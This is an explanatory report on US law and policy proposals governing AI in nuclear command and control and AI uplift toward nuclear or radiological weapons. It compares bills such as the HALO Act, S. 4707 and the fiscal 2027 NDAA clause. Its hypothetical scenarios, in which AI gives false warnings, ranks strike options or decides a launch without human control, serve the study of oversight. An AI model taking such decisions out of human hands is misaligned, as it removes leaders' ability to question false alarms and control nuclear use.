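# Nuclear and radiological risks from AI in national laws and policy proposals

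## Nuclear command, weapons knowledge and the kinds of government rules

Governments have tried to address two nuclear risks from artificial intelligence (AI) in law and policy. The first is that software takes over part of the decision to use nuclear weapons, either by ordering a launch or, less visibly, by shaping what leaders believe in the minutes before they order one. The second is that an AI model helps someone build a nuclear weapon or a device that spreads radioactive material. Rules about the launch decision bind armed forces and their commanders, while rules about weapons knowledge mostly concern the companies that build AI models and the agencies that test them. The United States has written more of both kinds of rules than any other government.

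### From warning to launch

Nuclear-armed states run their weapons through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and relay the decision and order to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version consists of about 250 ground, space and airborne systems. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the standard for the system as "always/never", meaning that an order from the president must always get through and a weapon must never go off without one. These two requirements conflict, because every check against an unauthorised launch can also block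 an authorised one.

A launch in response to an incoming attack would pass through six steps: warning, assessment, options, presidential decision, authentication and transmission of the order, and execution.

Warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. Computers have long sorted these signals. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, traces automatic recognition of missile plumes to the satellites of the 1970s, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe alerts that the present system generates automatically when a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold. AI would use learned patterns in place of fixed thresholds, combine more sensors at once, and better separate warheads from decoys. According to the Federation of American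 Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, AI will arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

Someone must then judge whether the alert is real. The US looks for confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar. For an attack on North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, weighs the sensor data, and the assessment goes to the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference. In November 1979, a training tape severely tested this procedure by putting a false Soviet attack on NORAD's screens. Officers convened a threat assessment conference but, as Hays notes, did not escalate to the missile attack conference that would have prepared a response.

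An AI program could assist assessment by merging the feeds and attaching a confidence level to the result. Hays thinks well-designed software might make the warning clearer and so leave more time for more people to confer. But if one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw in it can corrupt both, and the two sources are no longer independent in the way the rule intends. The people on the conference may also accept the program's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

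The president gets strike options from the "football", a satchel that a military aide keeps close at all times and that reportedly holds prepared war plans. If time allows, the president can instead ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, to draw up an alternative. Software in the command centres already lays out choices and their consequences, and Saltini and colleagues foresee AI tools that would continuously generate, evaluate and reprioritise strike options as intelligence comes in. All of this counts as decision support, in which AI sorts, warns, ranks or advises and a person decides, though from a list that the software has put in order.

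The decision is the shortest step. Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. After subtracting the time for detection, conferring and transmission, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI could take over this step only by deciding in the president's place, which no American official proposes. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China reached a nonbinding understanding that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that this understanding draws attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI used throughout the rest of the system may give leaders false confidence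 in the information they see.

The president authenticates the order by reading codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM turn the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it at once by radio, satellite, and very-low-frequency signals that reach submerged submarines. Pre-programmed software already composes these messages once a human has decided. AI could find surviving routes through a damaged network faster than any operator, or flag a forged order, but it could also delay a real order or let a false one through.

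Crews execute the order after checking the message against sealed codes. Two people must act together, and electronic locks called permissive action links keep most US weapons from arming without the right code. Commanders can recall a bomber but not a missile. At this stage, AI could monitor the status of weapons and spot anomalies. Hays points out that the locks exist partly to slow the process and leave room for final human oversight, so a system tuned for speed would work against that purpose.

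Rules that demand a "human in the loop" require a person to take a necessary step before a system acts, but they differ on which of these steps the person must take. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised a human for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, and "informing" plausibly covers warning and assessment. A rule that covers only the decision to launch lets software handle those earlier steps.

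### One person's authority

In the United States, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service traces this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The president may take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command". Officers have a duty to follow only legal orders, but the Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

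The better reading is that the president alone holds legal authority over nuclear use and the defence secretary only advises. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* requires the president's explicit authorisation and lists the secretary among the advisers. Hays calls the president the sole authority in his introduction, but elsewhere describes the president and the secretary as together holding ultimate legal authority.

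The president's sole authority also covers first use. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a president who chose to do so would skip warning and assessment and start with the options. The only legal barrier is the laws of armed conflict. For AI policy, this means that even if a law requires a human decision, that decision can still rest with one person, who could be misled.

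Other governments arrange nuclear command differently. India has a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister and supported by an Executive Council. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" with instructions for submarine captains if all communications fail. Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that requires the nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

### Two kinds of device, and the knowledge behind them

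Laws on AI and weapons usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. The grouping is convenient for drafters, but radiological and nuclear weapons differ enormously in how hard they are to make and how much harm they can do.

A nuclear weapon releases energy from a nuclear chain reaction. Building one requires highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which are scarce, closely guarded and very hard to make without the industrial resources of a state. It also requires specialists in several fields with practical experience that can't be gained from reading. The basic physics has been public since the 1940s, but governments protect the details of design and production. A single weapon can destroy a city. Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima by the end of 1945 range from about 70,000 to 140,000.

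A radiological device spreads radioactive material or exposes people to it, without a nuclear explosion. The material can come from ordinary sources in hospitals and industry, and making a device takes far less skill and knowledge than making a nuclear weapon. It also usually kills far fewer people, and most of the damage comes from contamination, panic and the cost of cleaning up. In a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, for example, scavengers took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and the authorities had to demolish houses.

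For either project, uplift is the added ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other sources, such as the internet. The amount depends on the comparison. A model that explains fission correctly gives no uplift to someone with a physics textbook, but one that finds the mistake in a half-trained person's plan might give a good deal, even if every fact it draws on is public. Uplift in knowledge does not supply uranium, and much of the later disagreement is about this limit.

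American law has an unusual category for the nuclear part of this knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning any of the following, unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

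Restricted Data is classified by law from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government releases it. Lawyers call this "born secret". Other secrets are classified only when an official decides to classify them, under rules that the president sets by executive order. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that doing so will injure it.

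Courts have not settled how far secrecy rules on nuclear weapons knowledge apply to private people. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although its author had put it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the principle. Much the same question arises when a language model assembles scattered public facts into something new.

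A company cannot freely test whether its model contains weapons secrets, because a test with real answers would itself involve Restricted Data. This is why the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the arm of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, is involved. Saltini and colleagues report that the specifics of its work with the AI company Anthropic on the nuclear risks of the Claude model remain classified. Information about radiological devices falls largely outside Restricted Data. The Act classes caesium and similar sources separately, as byproduct material, and most information about them is open.

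### What each kind of rule can do

"The United States bars AI from X" can refer to anything from a criminal statute to a sentence in a speech. The instruments differ in whom they bind and how easily they can be undone, and the first does not always determine the second. The federal instruments are listed here in rough order of legal force, followed by state law, which falls outside that order.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it, and how |
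|---|---|---|
| Enacted prohibition | Whoever Congress names, including the executive branch | Congress, by a new law; a court, if the law is unconstitutional |
| Bar on spending | Officials who control the money | Congress, by a new law or by letting the bar lapse |
| Executive order | Federal agencies | The president, by signature; Congress, by statute; a court, if the order exceeds the president's powers |
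| National security memorandum | Federal agencies | The same people, though a president can act without publishing anything |
| Pentagon directive | The department's military and civilian staff | The defence secretary or the president |
| Statement of policy in a statute | Nobody, in terms that a court would normally enforce | Congress, by a new law |
| Bill | Nobody | It dies if the two-year Congress ends before enactment |
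| State law | People and companies within the state's reach | The state legislature; Congress, by overriding it; a court |

An enacted prohibition is the hardest kind to remove, because repeal needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. However, a president could argue that Congress may not restrict decisions to launch nuclear weapons because the Constitution gives that authority to the commander in chief, and courts have not resolved the question.

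Spending bars avoid some of that argument, since the Constitution gives Congress control of the money. Officials who violate one can be disciplined and, if the violation is wilful, prosecuted. But a bar often covers only one year's funds and lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress usually puts these bars in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 act held back certain Air Force money until the service delivered a plan for replacing its airborne command post. A 2023 bill on AI and nuclear launch would also have worked by restricting funding.

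A statement of policy can look like a binding rule but has much less legal effect. In the NDAA for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and included among them the principle that carrying out a presidential order requires positive human action. Congress would have to pass another law to delete that statement, but an official who ignored it would probably break no enforceable rule.

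Executive orders bind federal agencies immediately, but a president can revoke them with a signature. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. An order also cannot override a statute. Trump's September 2025 order on the Department of Defense, for example, could only add "Department of War" as a secondary title, and the department's legal name did not change. Orders apply to private companies only where a statute or a contract gives the president power over them.

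A national security memorandum, such as the one Biden issued on AI in October 2024, generally has the same legal force as an executive order. But a president does not have to publish it, can attach a classified annex, and can replace it without telling anyone outside government.

Pentagon directives rank below both. According to the Department of Defense, the president issues guidance for nuclear planning first, the defence secretary issues guidance to implement it, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs then gives guidance to the commanders. A directive can be far more detailed than a statute, and service members can face punishment for disobeying it, but the department it restrains also writes, interprets and amends it. Outsiders may be unable to read it. Hays notes that the directives governing the certification of NC3 systems (the formal proof that a system will behave exactly as intended)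 are classified.

State laws matter only for the risk from weapons knowledge. A state can require an AI developer that does business there to assess or report CBRN risks, but it has no power over the federal armed forces. Congress can also override state AI rules by passing a federal law.

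## The case for a law that bars AI from launching nuclear weapons

The American promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches rests mostly on documents that the executive branch can rewrite on its own. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review includes the promise, but the next review can leave it out. The first argument for a statute is that a president who wanted to drop the rule would have to win votes in both houses of Congress, and the public would see it happen.

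The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* builds on existing policy. Its findings quote the 2022 review, a State Department declaration of February 2023, and the advice of a national commission on AI that Washington should publicly affirm human authority over nuclear use and seek the same from Russia and China. The sponsors wanted to put the same rule into law, which is harder to change than policy. Another finding inadvertently shows how easily policy changes. It quotes the November 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon had replaced in January 2023, about three months before the bill appeared.

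Senator Adam Schiff of California went further to address the same worry in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. His bill would hold autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", less than three weeks before President Trump returned to office. Later revisions to the principles would not loosen that requirement, and the defence secretary would have to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect.

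The 2023 sponsors also had a legal reason. Their bill would declare that nuclear weapons systems outside meaningful human control "cannot properly adhere to international humanitarian law". It cites an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. If that is right, better software wouldn't help and the ban should be permanent. But the argument fits drones better than nuclear weapons, because a warhead over a city kills the same people whether a person or an AI ordered the launch. Keeping a person in the nuclear decision is useful mainly because that person might doubt a false alarm.

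A ban is also easier to pass while nobody in government wants AI to launch nuclear weapons. Ken Buck, a Republican congressman from Colorado, joined Democrats in backing the 2023 bill. In June 2026 the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted a version of the ban, as the Arms Control Association reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The sponsors of the 2026 bills have made agreement easier by also supporting military AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan opens her *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* by declaring that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" the technology. A summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), argues that the United States must move quickly because of the pace of China and Russia, and that moving quickly requires matching care. His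 office's press release, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), also criticizes the Pentagon for trying to blacklist AI companies that insisted on their own safeguards.

A statute preserves only the words that Congress picks, though, and the sponsors have picked very different ones.

### The spending bar of 2023

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the 2023 bill with three colleagues, and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck backed the same ban in the House. The bill would have barred spending federal funds to use an autonomous weapons system that lacks meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or "to select or engage targets for the purposes of launching a nuclear weapon".

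The ban covered funds "for any fiscal year", so it would not have lapsed after a year. It also covered all federal money, so it would have applied to the Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, as well as the Pentagon.

Two definitions carry most of the weight. The bill borrows the first from Directive 3000.09, under which an autonomous weapons system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The sponsors fixed this definition to the directive as it stood on the day of enactment, which would have stopped the Pentagon from narrowing the law by editing its own directive. The second definition is the bill's own. Meaningful human control means that a person controls:

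- the selection and engagement of targets;
- the time, location and manner of use.

This standard is demanding, since an officer who approved a strike would still fail it by letting software choose when to launch or which targets to hit.

The two definitions are compatible only because the bill counts a weapon as autonomous if it "can" pick its own targets. A system that is able to act alone, but that its operators keep under close control, is therefore autonomous and still meets the requirement that a person pick the targets. The bill would have allowed the armed forces to own such a system, so long as they never let it choose or strike nuclear targets by itself.

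The bar has a large gap because it applies only to autonomous weapons systems. A program that warns of an attack or ranks strike options can't engage a target, so the bill would not have covered it, even if it were a highly capable model advising the president. The binding section also doesn't mention AI, so it could have applied to a crude automatic trigger that contained none. The term appears in the title and in a nonbinding statement that AI should not make the decision to launch.

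The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) never passed, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct.

### From "should not" to "prohibited"

Congress instead enacted the statement of policy in the fiscal 2025 NDAA, which has almost none of the 2023 bill's legal force. It replaces the bill's funding ban ("None of the funds") with the phrase "should not compromise" and omits the definition of meaningful human control.

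Unlike some later bills, the statement favours positive human action when the armed forces carry out a president's order, as well as human control of the decision itself. But Congress did not back it by withholding money, as it did a year later over the Air Force's airborne command post.

Slotkin's bill, which she introduced on 17 March 2026, replaces the "should" with a flat prohibition. Its nuclear provision, a single line, would bar the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon".

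The bill uses a 2020 statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Warning software and option-ranking software would count. The word "execution", which the bill does not define, limits the ban.

The waiver in Slotkin's bill shows how differently she treats nuclear and conventional weapons. The bill also bars autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the defence secretary could waive that bar for one system for up to a year, and renew the waiver. To do so the secretary would have to certify two things in writing to the congressional defence committees:

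- extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver;
- the system is no more likely to depart from the commander's intent than trained human operators doing the same job.

The secretary could not delegate the power to grant exceptions and would have to notify Congress within five days. Slotkin would let evidence of good performance justify an exception for conventional weapons, but would allow no exception for nuclear launch, regardless of test results or emergencies.

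If there is to be an absolute rule for AI, it should bar AI from launching nuclear weapons. An AI's error rate cannot be compared with that of human operators, because no operator has a record of launching nuclear weapons under attack. Allowing waivers would add discretion but little knowledge, since they could rest only on simulations.

### Three more bills in June 2026

Three more proposals reached the Senate within five days in early June. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) links them to the rapid spread of military AI in the American war with Iran and the war between Russia and Ukraine. The proposals mainly concern conventional weapons, and nuclear provisions are a small part of two and absent from the third.

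Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, working with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. The bill would require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons and AI so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. They must be able to understand the setting in which the system works, supervise the system, intervene or stop it, and keep it within the law. This duty is general, and the bill has no nuclear clause.

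A nuclear strike is a use of force under the bill's definition, so the duty would apply to it. However, the bill is poorly suited to nuclear weapons. It concerns commanders and operators, while the president decides on nuclear use, and a missile cannot be called back after launch. The design rules also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only when appropriate to the system's design.

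Kelly's bill would do more about false alarms than the launch bans would. It would create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons or military AI, modelled on safety reporting in aviation. If an AI program raised a false missile alert and an officer caught it, the incident would belong in the repository even though nothing followed. Defence officials would give Congress classified briefings on the trends at least twice a year. None of the launch bans would produce such a record, and the false alarm of 1979 suggests how much could be learned from one.

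Schiff introduced his HALO Act on 8 June. As written, its nuclear clause is the widest of any of these bills. It would bar anyone from using the Pentagon's AI with the intent, purpose or outcome of "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, including decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The language closely follows the 2022 nuclear review, so it covers warning and advice as well as the transmission of orders and the crews who carry them out. Because the clause includes the word "outcome", removing a person would be unlawful even if nobody intended it.

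The exceptions at the end of Schiff's bill may greatly narrow what its nuclear clause covers. The section containing that clause does not apply to unarmed platforms, which would seem to include warning satellites, or to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the second exception covers software for warning or for ranking options, which would leave the clause covering little more than the weapons themselves.

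A weakness in this argument is that an exception for everything that isn't a weapon would nullify most of this section of the bill. The section also forbids the Pentagon to use AI to infer people's religion or emotions, or to track them inside the United States without legal authority, and weapons don't do those things. It expressly covers intelligence analysis and operational planning too. Courts usually avoid readings that make a provision pointless, so the better reading is that the clause still applies to advisory software to some extent. A sponsor could make sure of that by rewriting the exception.

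Coons and Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707) on the same day. Coons is the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee and Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, which helps to explain why this bill advanced furthest. Under the bill, the defence secretary "may not use autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon".

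Three features of the drafting matter:

- The ban covers "autonomy" as well as AI, so a simple automatic trigger could not escape by having no learned model inside it.
- The bill has a long list of exceptions, for mines, unarmed platforms, defensive weapons and so on, but these apply to its review requirements and not to its prohibitions. The nuclear ban therefore avoids the problem in Schiff's text.
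- The ban begins with the words "except as may be provided in another statute". The defence secretary could not create an exception under those words, and a later Congress could create one without them. They would matter mainly if government lawyers claimed to find permission in some other law.

Coons and Reed's bill relies on testing for AI used in warning and advice. A senior Pentagon official would have to review an AI capability before prototyping or formal development and again before the armed forces fielded it, and each approval would last three years. The tests would have to include realistic conditions and possible interference by an adversary. An AI program in nuclear command seems clearly to fall under these rules, because the bill's higher-risk category includes AI whose failure would severely affect a mission. But the bill's exceptions again include systems that are not weapons,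 confusingly under a heading that mentions only autonomous weapons, so even the duty to test such a program is debatable.

These bills also differ in whom they would bind. Slotkin's would bind the Department of Defense, and Coons and Reed's would bind its secretary, who only advises on nuclear use. Neither is addressed to the president, who makes the decision. But a president who wanted to let software decide would need the department's networks and crews, so a ban on the department would still be an obstacle. Such a ban might also fare better in court than a direct order to the commander in chief. The 2023 bill would have bound anyone who spent federal money, and Schiff's would also apply to any other agency that received the Pentagon's AI.

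### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June 2026, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The Arms Control Association found that the draft largely follows that bill and adds substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, the version from which the committee begins its work. Provisions in the base text don't need a separate vote to be included, so opponents must win a vote to remove them.

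The draft, S. 4784, would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Adding "detonation" to Coons and Reed's wording closes a small gap, since gravity bombs are dropped from aircraft rather than launched. The committee took the duty of ultimate human responsibility and the incident repository from Kelly's bill. It did not adopt the ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had proposed on 2 June.

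The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would do most of the work of checking that these systems function, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The nuclear ban would not obviously depend on that office, but the safeguards for warning and advice would depend on it more, because testing is one of the few checks the draft would place on such software before the armed forces use it.

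Public descriptions have made the nuclear clause sound broader than it is. Bloomberg Law (2026), in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, reported that the measure "essentially bans" using AI or autonomous technology to launch nuclear weapons. The quoted wording bars using AI for the *decision* to launch, but a launch also involves much work before and after that decision.

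### One launch under three wordings

Suppose satellites and radars detect missiles heading toward the United States. An AI model combines their data and reports an attack with high confidence, and the commander of NORAD accepts its assessment. A second program ranks three strike options, with the largest first. The president chooses that option and reads out the codes. A third program finds a working route through a damaged network and transmits the order. Crews check the message, and two people in each crew act together to launch.

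No court has interpreted the wording of these bills. The table below shows how they apply to this launch on their most natural reading. In the second-to-last row, the scenario is changed so that AI makes the decision, and in the last row, so that AI carries out a standing order.

| What the AI does | "Execution of launching" (Slotkin) | "Decision to initiate the launch" (Coons and Reed; Senate committee) | "Select or engage targets" (2023 bill) |
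|---|---|---|---|
| Gives warning of an attack | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ranks the strike options | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Transmits the order that the president approved | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| Decides to launch and sends the order to human crews | Arguable | Covered | Arguable |
| Launches without a crew, under an order the president gave in advance | Covered | Arguable | Covered |

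Nobody in the original story breaks the Senate committee's rule, because the president made the decision and the software acted only before and after it. That is true even if the warning was false and the United States has therefore started a nuclear war.

The committee's wording is better read narrowly, as not covering the ranking of options. Coons and Reed's text bars the use of AI "for" the decision, which could be stretched to include a program that advises the president, since such a program is in some sense used for a decision. But a bill whose stated policy is to maximise the use of AI is unlikely to ban decision support, and if Congress wanted such a ban, it would surely have written it more plainly.

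Ranking targets comes closer to what the 2023 bill prohibits, because a strike option is largely a list of targets. If software compiled the list and the president approved the option by name in a few minutes, one could reasonably doubt that a person controlled the selection. The bill still wouldn't apply, because the ranking program can't engage a target and so isn't an autonomous weapons system. To bring the program under the bill, a lawyer would have to treat the software, the network and the missiles as one system, which is hard to do when human crews work between the software and the missiles.

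Slotkin's wording is hardest to apply to transmission. A broad reading of "execution" would make the third program unlawful, because sending the order is part of carrying it out. A narrow reading would cover only the launch itself. The broad reading would prohibit one of the more useful things AI could do in nuclear command, which is to find a route through a damaged network and help make sure that a genuine order arrives. Unless Congress defined the word, Pentagon lawyers would decide which reading applies, perhaps in a classified opinion.

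The committee's clause does what its supporters want when the AI itself decides to launch. Slotkin's wording is uncertain in that case. If a program issues the order and human crews turn the keys, people have carried out the launch, so a literal reader could say that AI took no part in the "execution". The 2023 bill has a similar problem, because a system that needs crews to act for it does not engage targets on its own. A judge would probably consider the purpose of either text and reject such a reading, but drafters could remove the doubt with a few words.

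A president might give the armed forces a standing order to let an automatic system fire if it detects an attack and nobody in authority responds. Slotkin's ban covers this because AI carries out the launch, and the 2023 bill covers it because no person controls the time of use. Under the committee's wording, the government could argue that the president had already made the decision and that the software only established that the condition had been met. The stronger argument is that deciding to launch on a particular day requires judging that an attack is under way, and here the software makes that judgment. But a statute meant to prevent automatic retaliation should not depend on winning that argument.

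A clause that barred AI from both deciding to launch and carrying out the launch would cover both variations. It would need a short definition that excluded communications software, and it would still not address the false warning in the original story.

Schiff's wording is the only one that could cover that warning, because it requires human involvement throughout the whole chain. In the story, the NORAD commander reviewed the model's report, so even Schiff's bill would allow it. If the alert had gone straight to the president's screen with no officer in between, the bill would forbid it, unless the exception for systems that aren't weapons applied. But the clause requires only that a person be present, so a commander who approved every alert within seconds would satisfy it.

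### The fiscal 2027 bill

The committee's nuclear clause was the most likely of these proposals to become law because it was part of the NDAA, which Congress passes every year. Most stand-alone bills never receive a vote.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill, H.R. 8800, on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House later passed it. The Senate committee reported S. 4784 on 15 June. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to limit debate on whether to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. LegiScan's page on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists further attempts to begin debate on 20, 23 and 27 July. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the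 bill the House had passed with the Senate committee's draft.

The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the NDAA's future as uncertain, chiefly because the parties disagreed about total defence spending and possible new military action against Iran. By early December party leaders were reportedly considering combining the NDAA with a government funding bill so that both would pass, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Neither account lists AI launch authority among the main disputes. That probably improves the clause's chances, although negotiators also drop provisions that nobody is pressing for.

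The fate of the clause was still undecided on 4 December 2026. Bloomberg's Eastland reported that the negotiators had not yet released the final text, though people familiar with the talks expected it within days. The committee's approval in June settled little because, according to her report, which was about export controls on AI chips, the White House and the departments usually press for last changes when the House and Senate reconcile their versions. A year earlier the chipmaker Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to remove a measure on chip exports from the defence package.

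If the clause survives and the president signs the act, U.S. law will ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. If the negotiators drop the clause, or Congress adjourns without passing the act, the 2026 bills will expire in early January. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, but most of the sponsors are Democrats, whose party will control the committees in the new Congress.

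## The case for leaving human control to executive policy

A defender of executive policy can argue that the Senate committee's clause is narrower than the policy the executive branch had already written for itself. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a person in the steps that inform the president's decision and in the steps that carry it out. Congress has to bargain over each word, and in June 2026 the bargaining produced a clause that covers only the decision. Enacting it could even do harm, because lawyers often infer that a legislature that bans one thing allows related things it doesn't mention. A ban on AI deciding to launch might therefore help a future administration argue that AI may handle warning and rank options with no person involved.

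Human control also requires time, which a law about AI can't provide. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) ends a passage on accidental war with its promise to keep a human in the loop. The passage explains that US land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that redundant sensors watch for an attack, and that US forces could absorb a first strike and still respond. The country therefore does not rely on launching before enemy missiles land, although it keeps the ability to do so. A president who can wait has time to question an alarm, and that time comes from choices about alert levels, submarines and war plans. Congress pays for the forces, but the president approves the guidance for using them and the defence secretary approves the plans.

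The command system also needs new software, and the Pentagon committed in the same review to modernising NC3. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, told a defence intelligence conference in October 2024 that he wanted AI to process information faster and support leaders in complex, time-sensitive situations, but that it must never make the decision for them. He also called for research into how errors in AI models could cascade and how AI could enter nuclear decisions indirectly. The Pentagon can adjust a policy case by case to allow the uses Cotton described, but a loosely worded statute, such as Slotkin's bill, could hinder them.

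Definitions also go out of date. The 2023 bill would have frozen its definition of an autonomous weapon, preventing the Pentagon from widening or narrowing it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should now include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, not just the drone that strikes. The Pentagon could make that change by signing a revised directive, while Congress would have to amend its law. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) acknowledge that standards in a statute can become outdated and hard to adjust. They are open to writing parts of the directive into law, but suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons might be set to expire after one or two years.

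The constitutional argument is less persuasive than it first appears, because a ban on AI deciding to launch protects the president's authority in almost every case. It restricts only a president who wants to give that authority to AI. A law that dictated how the president receives warnings or sends orders, however, might well intrude on his powers as commander in chief.

### Three policies and their wording

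Each posture review sets out an administration's nuclear strategy. In the 2022 edition, the Pentagon pledged to "maintain a human 'in the loop'" in all cases, for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The word "terminate" means a person must also take part in deciding to stop a nuclear war. But the Pentagon did not define "critical" or "in the loop", so a hasty approval of an AI program's alert might satisfy the pledge, as under Schiff's bill.

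Three months later, in January 2023, the Pentagon reissued its rules on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that the human-judgment standard does not require manual control, so a person could assess the battlefield, decide to deploy a weapon and then let it operate alone.

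The directive matters less to nuclear launch than its prominence suggests. Its policy section never mentions nuclear weapons, and it does not apply to unarmed platforms or non-weapon systems, which include most of the satellites and software in NC3. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless cites the directive as evidence that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive sets conditions for building and using weapons that, by its own definition, can act without an operator, and it does not require an operator in the loop.

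The Biden White House issued the most specific nuclear rule in October 2024. Its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from using AI with the "intent or purpose" to "remove a human 'in the loop' for actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The White House released the framework alongside President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, which called for it, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

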